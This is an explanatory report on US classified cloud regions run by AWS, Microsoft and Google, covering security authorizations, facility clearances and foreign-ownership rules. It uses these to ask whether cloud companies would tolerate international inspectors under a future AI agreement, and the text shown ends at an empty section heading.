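# Classified cloud regions and security reviews of cleared contractors: what they show about cloud companies' tolerance for outside inspectors

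## Why government secrets sit in company data centers, and who checks them

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Microsoft and Google run very large data centers around the world and rent out the computing power. People in the industry call companies of this size hyperscalers. The three companies also run separate systems for the United States government that hold Secret and Top Secret information. To win and keep that work, they let the government vet and inspect their ownership, staff, buildings and machines.

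If governments ever agree on limits to advanced AI, someone will have to check that the limits are being followed, and much of that checking would happen in data centers that these companies own. One argument is that the companies would tolerate it because they already tolerate government inspectors around some of their most sensitive work. Whether that follows depends largely on who the inspectors work for and what they inspect.

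A cloud region is a group of data centers, usually in one part of a country, that a provider runs as a single cloud. Customers choose which region stores their data. In a classified cloud region, the government has authorized the provider to hold Secret or Top Secret information. The region is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or to any less trusted network, so nobody can log in from an ordinary office computer. New software has to come in by a controlled route, such as a disk that someone has checked and carried across. Remote users reach the region over government networks that operate at the same level of secrecy.

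### What makes information Secret or Top Secret

The Obama administration's *Executive Order 13526* (2009) sets the rules for classifying information. An official with the right authority must be able to identify or describe the damage that disclosure would do to national security. The information must also fall into one of eight categories, such as military plans, intelligence sources or the weak points of infrastructure. And it must belong to the government, be produced by or for it, or be under its control. Under that last condition, a company's trade secrets do not become classified merely because they are valuable or even dangerous.

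The level depends on how bad the damage would be.

| Level | Damage to national security that officials expect from disclosure | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Confidential | Damage | Test data on a weapon |
| Secret | Serious damage | A shortage of an important piece of military equipment |
| Top Secret | Exceptionally grave damage | The strategic plan for the overall conduct of a war |

The order defines the levels but doesn't illustrate them, so these examples come from older Defense Department guidance, some of it from 1964, collected in the Federation of American Scientists' *Classification Levels*. That text also gives a rough rule that each step up the scale means about ten times as much damage. The steps have to be large to be meaningful because officials cannot measure damage precisely. Under the 2009 order, an official in real doubt between two levels must choose the lower one.

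Most classified documents have historically been Secret. According to the count reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists text, agencies made about 6.6 million derivative classification decisions in fiscal year 1991, in which someone marks a new document because it draws on an existing secret. They marked 74% of those documents Secret and 8% Top Secret. The figures are old, but they give some idea why a cloud that handles nothing above Secret is worth building.

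Intelligence that could reveal a source or a method of collection or analysis carries a further restriction and is called sensitive compartmented information (SCI). SCI is not a fourth level above Top Secret. *Back to the arcane world of classification markings*, a newsletter from the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (RCFP), distinguishes classification, which grades the harm disclosure would cause, from control, which limits access among people with the same clearance. For example, a report based on an intercepted phone call may be Top Secret, and it also belongs to a control system called Special Intelligence. An analyst with a Top Secret clearance may not read it without being admitted to that system. Reports from human spies and spy satellites have their own control systems. RCFP notes that control also covers storage, down to the kind of lock on the door.

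### How contractors came under one program

The government hires companies to build its aircraft and write most of its software, and a company cannot build a missile guidance system without knowing what the missile has to do. Cloud providers hold secrets because agencies store files on their machines, though the providers' staff may have no use for the information.

According to the Department of Defense's *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020), about 21 agencies used to write their own security rules for the companies they hired. As a result, a contractor working for several agencies might need different types of safe for the same classified item. In April 1990, President George H. W. Bush told the National Security Council to explore a single program that would improve security and save money. In January 1993, he signed *Executive Order 12829* (1993), which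 created the National Industrial Security Program (NISP). The program's basic rule is that contractors must protect classified information to a standard equivalent to the government's own.

The order made the Secretary of Defense the program's executive agent, responsible for inspecting contractors and deciding which companies and employees may have access. Other agencies sign agreements to use the Defense Department's services. The Department of Energy, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and, since 2015, the Department of Homeland Security also have their own security responsibilities. A small office at the National Archives, the Information Security Oversight Office, oversees the whole program.

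That office can visit contractors too. But if an agency head thinks a visit would pose an exceptional national security risk, the agency head can ask the National Security Council to refuse it, and the office cannot visit until the Council decides. This request can come from the agency whose secrets are at stake, but not from the company.

Inspectors also have no general right to enter any company. Under Executive Order 12829, inspections of contractors rest on the terms of a contract, license, grant or regulation. A company that wants Defense Department clearance signs a security agreement, promising to follow the manual and accept inspections. According to the Department of Defense, either side can end the agreement on 30 days' notice. A hyperscaler could in principle end the inspections within about a month, but it would lose its classified business.

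The manual itself, the NISPOM, first appeared in 1995 as a Defense Department publication. On February 24, 2021 it became a binding federal regulation, 32 CFR Part 117, and contractors had six months to carry out most of it. The change of legal form was smaller than it sounds. Companies without classified work still owe the manual nothing, and for companies that have such work the contract remains the link. But the department used the occasion to alter some of the contents:

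- All cleared contractor employees now have to report foreign travel and certain foreign contacts, and they need approval before most private trips abroad.
- Each cleared company's senior manager is accountable for the site's security and cannot hand that accountability to a subordinate.
- The overseeing agency may excuse a contractor from numbering every Top Secret item one by one if the items sit on an authorized computer system with other controls in place.

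The numbering change suits cloud computing because serial numbers make much less sense for files that software copies and moves all day than for paper in a safe.

Security is still expensive under the single program. The Department of Defense estimated that contractors approved to store secrets on their own premises spent about $1.4 billion protecting them in 2017. There were 3,658 such sites, out of more than 12,000 cleared facilities. The rest keep no secrets on site, though their staff may see them at a government office or another company's site. The size of the program can therefore overstate how much industry opens up to inspection.

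### Which agency does what

Most contractors deal with the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA). The Defense Department formed it in 2019 by merging its industrial security service with two organizations that vetted personnel. According to *Industrial Security* (2026), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), DCSA acts for the Defense Department and 35 other agencies and covers an estimated 90 to 95% of US classified contracts. It also vets people for clearances and authorizes contractors' classified computer systems. To keep a facility clearance, a company must take part in DCSA's recurring security reviews, according to the agency's *Security Review & Rating Process*.

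The Defense Information Systems Agency (DISA) runs much of the military's computer network. Before Defense Department offices put their data in a commercial cloud service, DISA assesses whether the service is secure enough for that grade of data. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA) assesses whether the company can be trusted with secrets and protects them properly. A large cloud company can therefore face reviews by both agencies over the same line of business.

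The intelligence agencies oversee their own material. The Director of National Intelligence sets the rules for SCI and controls access to it. Under Executive Order 12829, the Director may inspect contractors who handle it or arrange for the Secretary of Defense or the head of the CIA to do so. The National Security Agency (NSA) has a wider technical role. *Trump Releases National Security Systems Cybersecurity Policy* (Edwards, 2026) reported that a policy President Trump signed in June 2026 made the NSA's director the national manager for national security systems.

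The Defense Department can also exempt some of its most closely held work, known as special access programs, from DCSA oversight. The Code of Federal Regulations' *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (2020) relieves DCSA of oversight wherever the Secretary or Deputy Secretary of Defense approves such a carve-out. The 90 to 95% figure is a share of contracts, and it does not show that DCSA oversees the same share of the most sensitive work. For a Top Secret cloud region that serves intelligence agencies, the most important inspectors may well come from outside DCSA.

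### Three things that go by the name of inspection

Someone who says cloud companies are used to audits could mean any of three arrangements, and how much the claim proves depends on which one they mean.

Cloud providers routinely hire accounting or security firms to audit them, because large customers ask for it. The provider and the firm agree on what the firm will examine, and the provider pays for the work and shows the report to customers. The auditors may be strict and honest, but the provider chose them and can choose others next year.

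A company's own government can inspect it, as DCSA does in its reviews. The company does not pick the inspector and cannot replace one it dislikes. But both want to keep the government's secrets secret, and the inspector works for a customer. The company also has reason to trust that what the inspector learns will stay within a government it already deals with every day.

In the third arrangement, the inspectors come from an international body or a foreign state. The standard example is the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) visit private chemical plants. In Britain, companies that work with certain toxic chemicals must by law let them in, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero (DESNZ). The companies have no agreement with the inspectors themselves, but are bound by a law their government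 passed after agreeing to the inspections.

Only the third arrangement involves an outside inspector, if the term means someone who answers to neither the inspected company nor its home government. A DCSA official doesn't answer to AWS but does work for the American government, protecting its secrets. Inspectors from a rival state and international civil servants both count as outside inspectors, though a company might feel differently about the two. Treaties have used both. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) reviews 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. In treaties between two states, the parties inspected each other in 95% of cases, while in treaties among many states, the inspectors came from an institution in 47% of cases. Under the 1987 two-party treaty on intermediate-range missiles, Soviet inspectors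 monitored a Utah plant owned by Hercules, a private American company.

### The argument from existing inspections

The argument about AI is that hyperscalers already accept intrusive inspection by their own government and have built the security offices, records and habits it requires. They would therefore also accept outside inspectors under an international AI agreement, much as chemical companies accept visits from the OPCW. Because both premises are about inspection by a company's own government, the argument needs a further reason to expect companies to accept international inspectors. The chemical precedent is the obvious candidate.

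Written proposals for AI inspections lean on that precedent much more than on the clearance system. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) describes visits to declared data centers, with short-notice inspections modeled on the OPCW's when someone suspects cheating. A draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), points to the 1998 law that put the Chemical Weapons Convention into effect in the United States. Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a new inspectorate modeled on the OPCW, “especially for industry participation”, though they set aside whether states would agree to one. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates physical inspection as the most straightforward way to verify an agreement and the one with the strongest precedent, but notes that it takes a lot of labor. These proposals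 mostly argue that outside inspection of data centers could work, which is a separate question from whether the companies would welcome it, resist it or simply obey a law.

Industry's record on accepting outside inspectors is mixed. Britain brought in the Chemical Weapons Convention after intensive consultations with its chemical industry, according to DESNZ guidance for companies. But American drug companies lobbied in the 1990s against a plan to add inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention because they feared for their trade secrets, according to *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025). They opposed admitting other inspectors even though the Food and Drug Administration had been inspecting their factories for decades.

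## How AWS, Microsoft and Google run Secret and Top Secret clouds

The classified regions that AWS, Microsoft and Google run closely resemble their commercial clouds. DISA's *Cloud Service Provider (CSP) Security Requirements Guide (SRG)* (2025) sets the rules for companies that hold Defense Department data up to the Secret level. DISA expects such a company to run an exact or close copy of its commercial service on dedicated equipment. Only a provider under contract to a federal agency may offer this kind of cloud.

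An official who inspects a Secret region therefore probably also sees much of the technology behind the company's commercial business. That makes the existing inspections more relevant to AI than if the government's cloud were an entirely different product.

### How an air-gapped region works

A region usually occupies several sites. AWS divides each of its regions into availability zones, which are groups of data centers with their own buildings, power and network links. If one zone loses power, the others keep running. AWS's two Top Secret regions are more than 1,000 miles apart, so an inspector would have to visit several buildings in two parts of the country to see all of its Top Secret cloud.

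The buildings need approval too. A DISA rule reproduced in STIG Viewer (2024) requires Secret data to stay on dedicated cloud equipment in a facility approved for Secret information or higher. If the cloud is in one of the Defense Department's own data centers, the room must meet the department's standard for open storage, which allows classified material to be kept outside a safe. Data centers need this because their disks hold classified data while running. Sensitive compartmented information must be kept in a sensitive compartmented information facility (SCIF), a room or building that an intelligence agency has accredited for it.

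The people who run a classified region are also separate from the provider's ordinary workforce. Everyone with access to the systems of a Defense Department cloud for Secret information must be a US citizen, though permanent residents may do the same work in the most sensitive unclassified clouds. A janitor in the server rooms of a Secret cloud needs either a background investigation or an escort. AWS staffs its Top Secret cloud around the clock with cleared citizens. It could not easily rely on its commercial engineers, because the air gap stops them from logging in to fix a fault.

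Google Cloud's *About Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped* sets out how staff carry new software across the air gap to Google's product:

1. Someone downloads the software on a computer that has internet access and copies it to an external hard drive or a thumb drive.
2. They take the drive to the isolated site and load the files onto a machine there.
3. They compute a checksum, a short string of characters that changes if any part of the file changes, and compare it with the one for the original release.

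Staff at the site also need an offline copy of the manuals. A matching checksum indicates that the file arrived intact, but it can't reveal a flaw or back door already in the software when Google released it. To guard against those, the customer has to trust Google's development process or examine the software some other way. Palmer writes in *Google Public Sector achieves Top Secret and Secret cloud authorization* that Google follows a published framework for preventing software tampering and that a dedicated team examines selected hardware components for weaknesses.

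Classified regions tend to offer fewer services than commercial ones. When Microsoft announced that the Defense Department had approved its cloud for Secret data, that cloud offered more than 35 services, while 101 Microsoft services met the government's highest general standard for unclassified data. The air gap and the extra approvals are presumably among the causes of the difference.

Users also connect from approved rooms. Someone working with Secret data for the Defense Department uses a terminal in such a room to reach the cloud over SIPRNet, the department's network for Secret communications. Agencies already on a classified government network can connect to Microsoft's Secret cloud directly. Others can lease a private line that extends their own network into the region.

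A checkpoint called a cloud access point generally sits between the department's network and a commercial cloud. Its firewall lets the cloud answer requests from the department's side but blocks traffic that starts in the cloud, with specific exceptions. Other equipment monitors for intruders and malicious software. According to DISA, the main purpose is to protect the department's network from the provider's infrastructure and corporate networks. The department treats the provider's network as a possible source of attack even after vetting the company.

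The provider may know little about what runs on its machines. Its staff typically have no permission to look at customer data, although their duties could give them a way to reach it. Under DISA's rules, an agency that controls its own encryption keys doesn't even have to tell the provider about a data spill, which happens when someone puts information on a system that is not approved for it. The agency can deal with the spill by deleting the key, which makes the stored data unreadable.

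That arrangement helps keep secrets, but it would complicate an AI agreement because a provider that cannot see what its customers are doing cannot vouch for them to an inspector.

### AWS, Microsoft and Google compared

AWS was the first of the three to run a classified cloud. In 2011 it opened a region for sensitive but unclassified government data. In 2014 it opened its first Top Secret region, Top Secret-East, which it describes as the first air-gapped commercial cloud accredited for classified work. A Secret region followed in 2017. AWS's first big classified customer was the CIA, which signed a contract with the company in 2013, and this helps explain why the Top Secret region came before the Secret one.

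AWS has since opened a second region at each level. Top Secret-West opened in 2021, and Secret-West opened on October 22, 2025, according to AWS (2025). A second region lets an agency keep working if a disaster disables the first, and shortens the distance data travels to users in the western United States. AWS's announcement of Top Secret-West doesn't include the buildings' addresses or the name of their owner.

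Microsoft's Azure Government Secret has three regions, more than 500 miles apart, and is operated by cleared US citizens. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud opened in 2021 with more than 60 services, when the Secret cloud had 73. Microsoft said the Top Secret cloud had multiple regions far apart, but didn't say how many. The basic design is much like AWS's. Microsoft operates permanent regions that serve many agencies at once and connect to the government's classified networks.

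Google instead built Google Distributed Cloud air-gapped to run on the customer's own premises. Before installing it, Google surveys the site to check that it has enough space, power and cooling, and suitable network connections. A hardware company then ships the equipment already assembled in racks. Once installed, the system needs no connection to Google. A portable version in a rugged case, designed for places such as a forward military base, can stay disconnected indefinitely.

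Google also has a hosted version. It first won authorization for Secret and Top Secret intelligence work and for Top Secret defense work. Palmer (2025) announced in *Google Distributed Cloud (GDC) & GDC air-gapped appliance achieve DoD Impact Level 6 (IL6) authorization* that authorization for Secret defense data followed on May 28, 2025. Palmer noted that the system can run in data centers that Google manages and in forward locations.

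So the building an inspector enters may belong to Google or to the customer. If it's the customer's, Google still submits its equipment, software and staff to government scrutiny but does not open its own data centers. A Google authorization is therefore weaker evidence about access to the company's buildings when the system's location is unknown.

These clouds also carry advanced AI. In the 2025 announcement, Palmer wrote that Google's Gemini models were available for both Secret and Top Secret work. AWS is investing up to $50 billion in AI and supercomputing for its government, Secret and Top Secret regions, according to Washington Technology's *AWS launches Secret Cloud for industry's classified workloads*. The goal is 1.3 gigawatts of AI capacity, about the output of a large nuclear reactor. Washington Technology gives no breakdown between the classified and unclassified regions. If much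 of that capacity is built behind an air gap, an international agreement on AI computing would have to deal with very large data centers that foreign inspectors could not ordinarily enter.

### What the contracts are worth

The CIA's 2013 contract, called Commercial Cloud Services or C2S, was worth $600 million. AWS was the only provider, and the CIA bought the service on behalf of all the intelligence agencies.

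The agency then moved to several suppliers when it awarded the successor contract, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E), in November 2020. Washington Technology's *CIA makes awards for intelligence community's next massive cloud contract* (2020) named the winners as AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle. They can compete for individual orders over 15 years. The list comes from press reports, and Bloomberg Government's *CIA Awards Secretive Multibillion-Dollar Cloud Computing Deal* reported that the CIA would not confirm which companies had won or how many.

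The value of C2E is also uncertain. The usual figure, "tens of billions" of dollars, comes from a presentation the CIA gave companies before the competition, which Levinson reported in *CIA's Next Cloud Contract May Be Worth $10B*. The CIA never published an exact ceiling.

The Pentagon's main cloud contract is the Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC), which it awarded in December 2022. It lets the Department of Defense buy directly from cloud companies. According to ITPro's *Tech giants to share $9 billion Pentagon cloud computing contract*, JWCC consists of separate contracts with AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle that share a $9 billion ceiling and run until 2028.

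| Contract | Date | Companies | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIA, Commercial Cloud Services (C2S) | Awarded 2013 | AWS | $600 million |
| CIA, Commercial Cloud Enterprise (C2E) | Awarded 2020 | AWS, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Oracle, according to the press | "Tens of billions" over 15 years, by the CIA's early estimate |
| Pentagon, Joint Warfighting Cloud Capability (JWCC) | Awarded 2022 | AWS, Google, Microsoft and Oracle | Up to $9 billion until 2028 |
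| Pentagon, JWCC Unified Cloud Marketplace Core | Offers due October 2026 | Open to US-based hyperscalers | Up to $21.6 billion over 10 years |

A ceiling is the most the government may order, and actual spending can be much lower. By 2025 the Pentagon had placed more than $3 billion in orders under JWCC, about a third of the ceiling, according to DefenseScoop. Some of those orders were for unclassified work. A DISA program manager said in 2026 that most JWCC work was at the Secret level and the unclassified level just below it, according to AFCEA's *Lofty Goals for the Next Version of the Military Cloud*.

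DISA asked for offers on the follow-on in September 2026. Washington Technology's *Pentagon unveils first of two solicitations for its next big cloud contract* (2026) reported a ceiling of $21.6 billion over up to 10 years, with a five-year base period and an option for five more. Much of the increase comes from the longer term. Spread evenly, the old ceiling averages between $1.5 billion and $1.8 billion a year, and the new one about $2.2 billion.

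Edwards (2026), in *DISA Seeks Offers for $21.6B JWCC UCM Core Cloud IDIQ*, reported that the contract covers every level from unclassified to Top Secret with sensitive compartmented information. The tasks include auditing, logging, monitoring and managing supply chain risks. A company that bids is therefore offering to be watched as part of the service the government pays for. DISA is preparing a companion contract for smaller suppliers and other products that run on the big clouds.

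### Who authorizes and inspects what

No single agency inspects an entire classified cloud. Which agency inspects depends on whose information the cloud holds and on whether the inspection covers a company, a building or a computer system.

| What needs approval | Who decides | Rules |
|---|---|---|
| A cloud service for Defense Department information up to Secret | DISA | Impact Level 6 |
| A computer system for intelligence information | An intelligence agency | Intelligence Community Directive (ICD) 503 |
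| A building or room for sensitive compartmented information | An intelligence agency | ICD 705 |
| A defense contractor's own classified computer system | DCSA | NISPOM |
| A system for nuclear weapons data | The Energy Department | The department's own rules, under atomic energy law |
| The cloud company itself, as a defense contractor | DCSA | NISPOM, through a facility clearance |

Impact Level 6 is the top of a Defense Department scale for cloud services, which runs 2, 4, 5 and 6. Level 2 is for information that the department has released or that would do little harm if it got out. Levels 4 and 5 are for sensitive information that is not classified, and Level 6 is for information up to Secret. To reach Level 6 with a cloud outside the government's own data centers, a provider goes through several stages:

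1. A Defense Department organization sponsors the service.
2. A private assessment firm tests it against a long list of security controls. The firm must have approval from FedRAMP, the government-wide program for cloud security.
3. DISA and DCSA jointly check the firm's report.
4. A DISA official decides whether to grant a provisional authorization, which means that the service is secure enough to hold the department's data at that level.
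5. Each office that wants to use the service obtains its own authorization to operate, in which one of its officials accepts the remaining risk to its information.

In the second stage, the provider normally hires the firm that does the testing, as in an ordinary commercial audit. The arrangement is stricter than one a company sets up for its customers, because the government has approved the firm and checks its work. Even so, the provisional authorization does not by itself mean that DISA officials have walked through every data center.

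The department approves individual services rather than whole companies or buildings. When an agency rents a finished application, the provider is responsible for nearly everything. When it rents only basic computing power, the provider is responsible for the network, storage and physical machines, and the agency is responsible for the operating systems and programs it installs. Inspectors who look only at the provider's side can therefore miss much of what happens on the machines.

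After authorization, the provider sends DISA regular monitoring reports. It must give 30 days' notice of any significant change and six months' notice of a possible change of ownership. If the provider makes an unapproved change that affects security, DISA can revoke the authorization. DISA describes revocation as an extreme measure and says it would first work with the company to fix the problem. An agency whose systems depend on the cloud would also have reason to want to avoid revocation.

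#### Does an Impact Level 6 provider need a facility clearance?

Before granting a provisional authorization for Impact Level 6, DISA requires the provider either to have a facility clearance and cleared staff, including top corporate managers, or to show that it can meet the requirements for them. A company can apparently win the authorization before it has the clearance. It still has to get the clearance, because contracts for Impact Level 6 services carry the standard clauses on access to classified information, which bring the company into the industrial security program.

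The same holds if the provider runs the cloud inside a Defense Department data center. The department's assessors then examine the system, and the company must maintain its facility and personnel clearances. For a cloud on the company's premises, DCSA handles the facility clearance as it does for any other defense contractor and coordinates with DISA on the authorization.

As of January 2025, DISA's guide still left part of the process for outside clouds to be worked out with DCSA and the Pentagon's intelligence office as industrial security policy changed. This probably helps explain why descriptions of how a Secret cloud is approved mention both DISA and DCSA.

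#### Top Secret regions

Intelligence agencies, not DCSA, authorize Top Secret regions for intelligence work. DISA's guide doesn't apply to those regions because it stops at Secret and refers anything higher to other Defense Department policies.

Intelligence agencies follow two directives from the Director of National Intelligence. Under ICD 503, which covers computer systems, an official weighs the risk of running a particular system and decides whether to accept it and grant an authorization to operate. ICD 705 covers SCIFs, including how their walls are built and their doors are controlled. Microsoft's Top Secret cloud is authorized under ICD 503, and its buildings meet ICD 705. AWS cites ICD 503 for its Top Secret regions. In their launch announcements, both companies name the directives but not the agency that signed the approval.

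Even when a company runs a Top Secret region, DCSA may have granted its facility clearance and vetted many of the people who work there, and it may review the company's other sites. But good results in DCSA's security reviews would show little about the machines that hold the most sensitive intelligence, because other agencies inspect those machines and do not publish their findings.

Defense and intelligence security requirements overlap at the Secret level. AWS runs its Secret cloud under both Impact Level 6 and ICD 503 because defense and intelligence agencies both use it. Microsoft's Secret cloud has the same two approvals, and its buildings meet ICD 705. DISA and an intelligence agency can therefore both oversee the same region, each reviewing overlapping parts of the system for its own purposes.

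Congress gave the Energy Department control over nuclear weapons data, and a cloud's approval by the Defense Department or CIA doesn't automatically cover that data. The Energy Department's own security officials oversee any cloud for the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the department that maintains the warheads.

### AWS Secret Cloud for Industry

On June 30, 2026, AWS launched AWS Secret Cloud for Industry, which lets defense contractors work with Secret information in the same Secret regions that the Defense Department uses. Before that, contractors generally had to build their own isolated computer systems, in their own secure rooms, under DCSA's rules. AWS offers the service in its Secret-East region to companies and research institutions in the National Industrial Security Program.

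The first user was Northrop Grumman, a large, cleared defense contractor with its own secure facilities. AWS already had DISA's provisional authorization at Impact Level 6 for the service, but the contractor's work in the new setting still needed approval. According to Amazon, the service uses the same DCSA framework that contractors follow for classified systems on their own premises. AWS guides each customer through DCSA's approval and then sets up a private network connection from the customer's secure site to the region.

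MeriTalk reported that the contractor gets its own tenancy, a section of the cloud that other customers cannot enter. Its engineers can keep working from the same secure rooms, but AWS now owns and maintains the computers. Amazon says setting up a new classified environment takes days, compared with the months that buying and installing hardware usually takes. That estimate presumably excludes the time a contractor needs to get cleared.

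DISA's authorization covers the service that AWS runs, while DCSA's approval covers the contractor's use of it. DCSA's approval of Northrop Grumman's system therefore does not in itself show that DCSA has inspected AWS's data center. On AWS's side, DCSA does help check the assessment of Impact Level 6 services, and it oversees the clearances of defense contractors, including cloud companies. But outsiders can tell little about who examined what from a phrase such as "approved by DISA and DCSA."

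The service took years to arrange. AWS's head of public sector business, Dave Levy, credited DISA and DCSA for their partnership in the effort. Moving contractors' work from their own machines to a cloud that already held the department's secrets was slow even though all the parties were cooperating, they already had a common rulebook, and AWS stood to gain new customers. International inspectors would start without the shared rules or the commercial reward, so a company's experience with DISA and DCSA would not necessarily let it admit them quickly.

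The service also does not help a contractor that has no secure room to connect from. Section 874 of the 2025 defense authorization act may ease that problem by providing for a pilot program of classified facilities that several companies can share. An inspector at such a site would have to work out which company is responsible for the room and which for each system in it.

Other companies may join AWS, Microsoft and Google in this market. CoreWeave, which rents out computing power for AI, has a plan with Leidos, a large government contractor. To hold Secret defense information, CoreWeave's machines would need the same Impact Level 6 authorization as AWS's.

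## What a company accepts to obtain a facility clearance

A company that wants classified work needs a facility clearance, the government's decision that the company may have access to classified information at a given site. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* requires sponsorship by a government agency that needs the company's work or a contractor that already has a clearance, so the company cannot apply on its own. The sponsor can act as early as the bidding stage if bidders need classified information to make an offer.

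The company must be organized under American law, operate in the United States or its territories, and have a record of integrity and lawful conduct. It also needs enough cleared staff to run a security program. DCSA must also determine that no foreign interest has too much power over the company.

Once DCSA approves the sponsor's request, it registers the company and sends instructions, according to a government filing on OMB.report. Jones's *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board for cleared workers, reports that DCSA handles 1,500 to 1,700 request packages a year and returns 67% of them as incomplete.

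The company then signs the two-page security agreement. In the version from the Department of Defense (2020), the company accepts the current NISPOM and any later changes that the government decides national security requires. Government representatives may review the procedures, methods and facilities the company uses to comply, at reasonable intervals. If they find shortcomings, they send a written report. The agreement doesn't oblige the government to pay any of the company's security costs, though a separate contract can cover them.

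The agreement can be ended with 30 days' notice, but its terms stay in force for as long as the company holds classified information. A cloud provider would remain subject to inspections until agencies had moved their data elsewhere, which would probably take much longer than a month.

### Which managers need clearances

Every cleared company has to fill three posts, which the Code of Federal Regulations' *Procedures* describes:

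- The senior management official answers for the site's security, stays fully informed about its classified work and appoints the other two.
- The facility security officer supervises security from day to day.
- The insider threat official runs a program to detect employees who might steal, leak or sabotage.

One person can hold more than one post. All three officials must be US citizens, except in rare cases, and need personnel clearances at the same level as the company's facility clearance. If the company runs classified computers on its premises, it also appoints a cleared manager to oversee their security.

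The company must then list anyone else who owns a majority of it or can influence its management or its classified contracts. DCSA either requires each of them to hold a clearance or lets the company exclude them from classified information.

To exclude a director, the board passes a formal resolution and sends DCSA a copy. In it, the board affirms that the director will not need or have access to classified information and holds no position from which they could harm the company's classified work. A director with a Secret clearance can stay on the board of a company cleared at Top Secret under a narrower resolution that excludes them only from Top Secret information. Managers waiting for a clearance can also be excluded temporarily, but the security officer and the insider threat official cannot.

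Excluding some directors and executives from access to classified information makes clearance workable for a company with foreign directors or with executives who don't want the government looking into their private lives. As a result, some of the people who run the company may never learn what part of it does.

### Confining the clearance to part of a company

DCSA processes a parent company and its subsidiary separately. If it decides that the parent needs a clearance, that clearance must be at least as high as the subsidiary's. A federal rule reproduced by CustomsMobile lets the government exclude the parent instead when the subsidiary will do all the classified work, but officials must still consider whether anything about the parent poses an unacceptable risk.

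A company can also limit the clearance to particular sites. Branch offices must be cleared only if they need access to classified information, though the home office's clearance must be at least as high as any branch's. Storing classified material at a site requires additional approval. A company with offices in dozens of countries can therefore limit its clearance to an American subsidiary and a few sites.

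Google has a subsidiary that would suit this purpose. *Introducing Google Public Sector* (Kurian, 2022) announced a new company under Google LLC with a separate board and its own compliance and security operations. Government Technology's *Google Public Sector Appoints Its First Board of Directors* lists three retired generals, a former Air Force secretary and a former head of the CIA's science and technology directorate among the first directors. People with those careers would presumably be easier to clear than most directors. But Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, presented the subsidiary as a way to serve public-sector customers and didn't mention facility clearances or foreign ownership.

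Google advertised a post in Reston, Virginia, titled *Corporate Facility Security Officer Multidisciplinary Program Security Officer*. The officer would protect classified information across "multiple legal entities and CAGE codes" (CAGE codes are the identifiers the government gives to contractors and their sites), so Google's classified business apparently extends beyond a single legal entity. The officer would also be the main contact for DCSA, especially during on-site inspections.

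Amazon and Microsoft must have cleared entities too, since they hold contracts that require them. Amazon, Microsoft and Google don't have to publish which of their subsidiaries and sites have clearances or which directors they have excluded. The regulation also forbids a contractor to use its facility clearance in advertising. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of each company DCSA has authority to inspect.

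### Foreign ownership, control or influence

Every applicant also discloses its foreign ties on a form called SF 328, the Department of Defense's *Certificate Pertaining to Foreign Interests* (2025). The form has nine questions, and a company must answer yes if, for example:

- a foreign person owns 5% or more of any class of its stock;
- it owns 10% or more of a foreign business;
- a foreign person sits on its board or holds a management position;
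- it has any contract, agreement or understanding with a foreign person;
- it owes a foreign person money;
- it earned at least 5% of last year's revenue from one foreign person, or 15% from all foreign persons together.

"Foreign person" includes companies as well as individuals. Each yes answer requires supporting documents, and knowingly giving a false answer is a crime. The government treats completed forms as controlled information, so the hyperscalers' answers are not public.

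A global cloud company would have to answer yes to several questions about foreign ties, because it has foreign subsidiaries and customers and may well earn more than 15% of its revenue abroad. These answers don't disqualify it, but DCSA uses them to judge whether the company is under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI). That depends on whether foreign interests have power over the company, rather than on how much foreign business it does.

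Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Foreign ownership, control, or influence (FOCI)*, a company is under FOCI if a foreign interest has the power, whether or not it has been used, to direct the company's management or operations in a way that could expose classified information or harm classified work. Officials also weigh the foreign country's record of spying on the United States, any stake its government holds and the sensitivity of the information involved.

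An international inspector's right to order the company to switch off machines might amount to that kind of power, but a right to look around a data center would not obviously do so.

A company under foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) cannot get a facility clearance until it has addressed the FOCI. If the FOCI comes from ownership, the remedy depends mostly on how much control the foreign owner has.

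| Foreign owner's position | Remedy | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Too few votes to put anyone on the board | Board resolution | The board identifies the owner and certifies that it can keep the owner away from classified information |
| Entitled to a board seat, but not in control | Security control agreement | At least one cleared US citizen with no previous ties to either company joins the board |
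| In control | Special security agreement | The owner keeps a minority voice on the board, and access to the most closely held information usually requires a separate government decision |
| In control | Proxy agreement or voting trust | Cleared US citizens cast the owner's votes and run the company independently, with no extra limits on classified work |

In an example from DSS, DCSA's predecessor, a board resolution is enough when a British citizen owns 10% of a company's voting stock but cannot appoint a director. A company may have to accept stricter terms if a minority investor can veto the board's decisions, according to Corporate Compliance Insights.

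Under all of these remedies except a board resolution, the company sets up a permanent security committee of cleared directors, which meets with DCSA at least once a year. The company also needs a plan to keep foreign employees and visitors away from information they are not allowed to see, using measures such as special badges, escorts and separate work areas.

If the foreign influence comes from business dealings, the company can change or end a contract, repay a debt or reduce its foreign income. It can also separate the part of the business that does classified work from the rest.

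A listed company with worldwide business can still get a clearance because, if its foreign shareholders are numerous and small, none of them can direct its management. Foreign customers who buy computing power generally can't either. A separate American subsidiary reduces the remaining risk. Remedies for foreign ownership, control or influence (FOCI) are fairly uncommon even among cleared companies. According to ISI, a company that sells compliance services, about 920 of 13,129 cleared facilities, or 7%, are under a FOCI plan.

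### What companies complained about in March 2026

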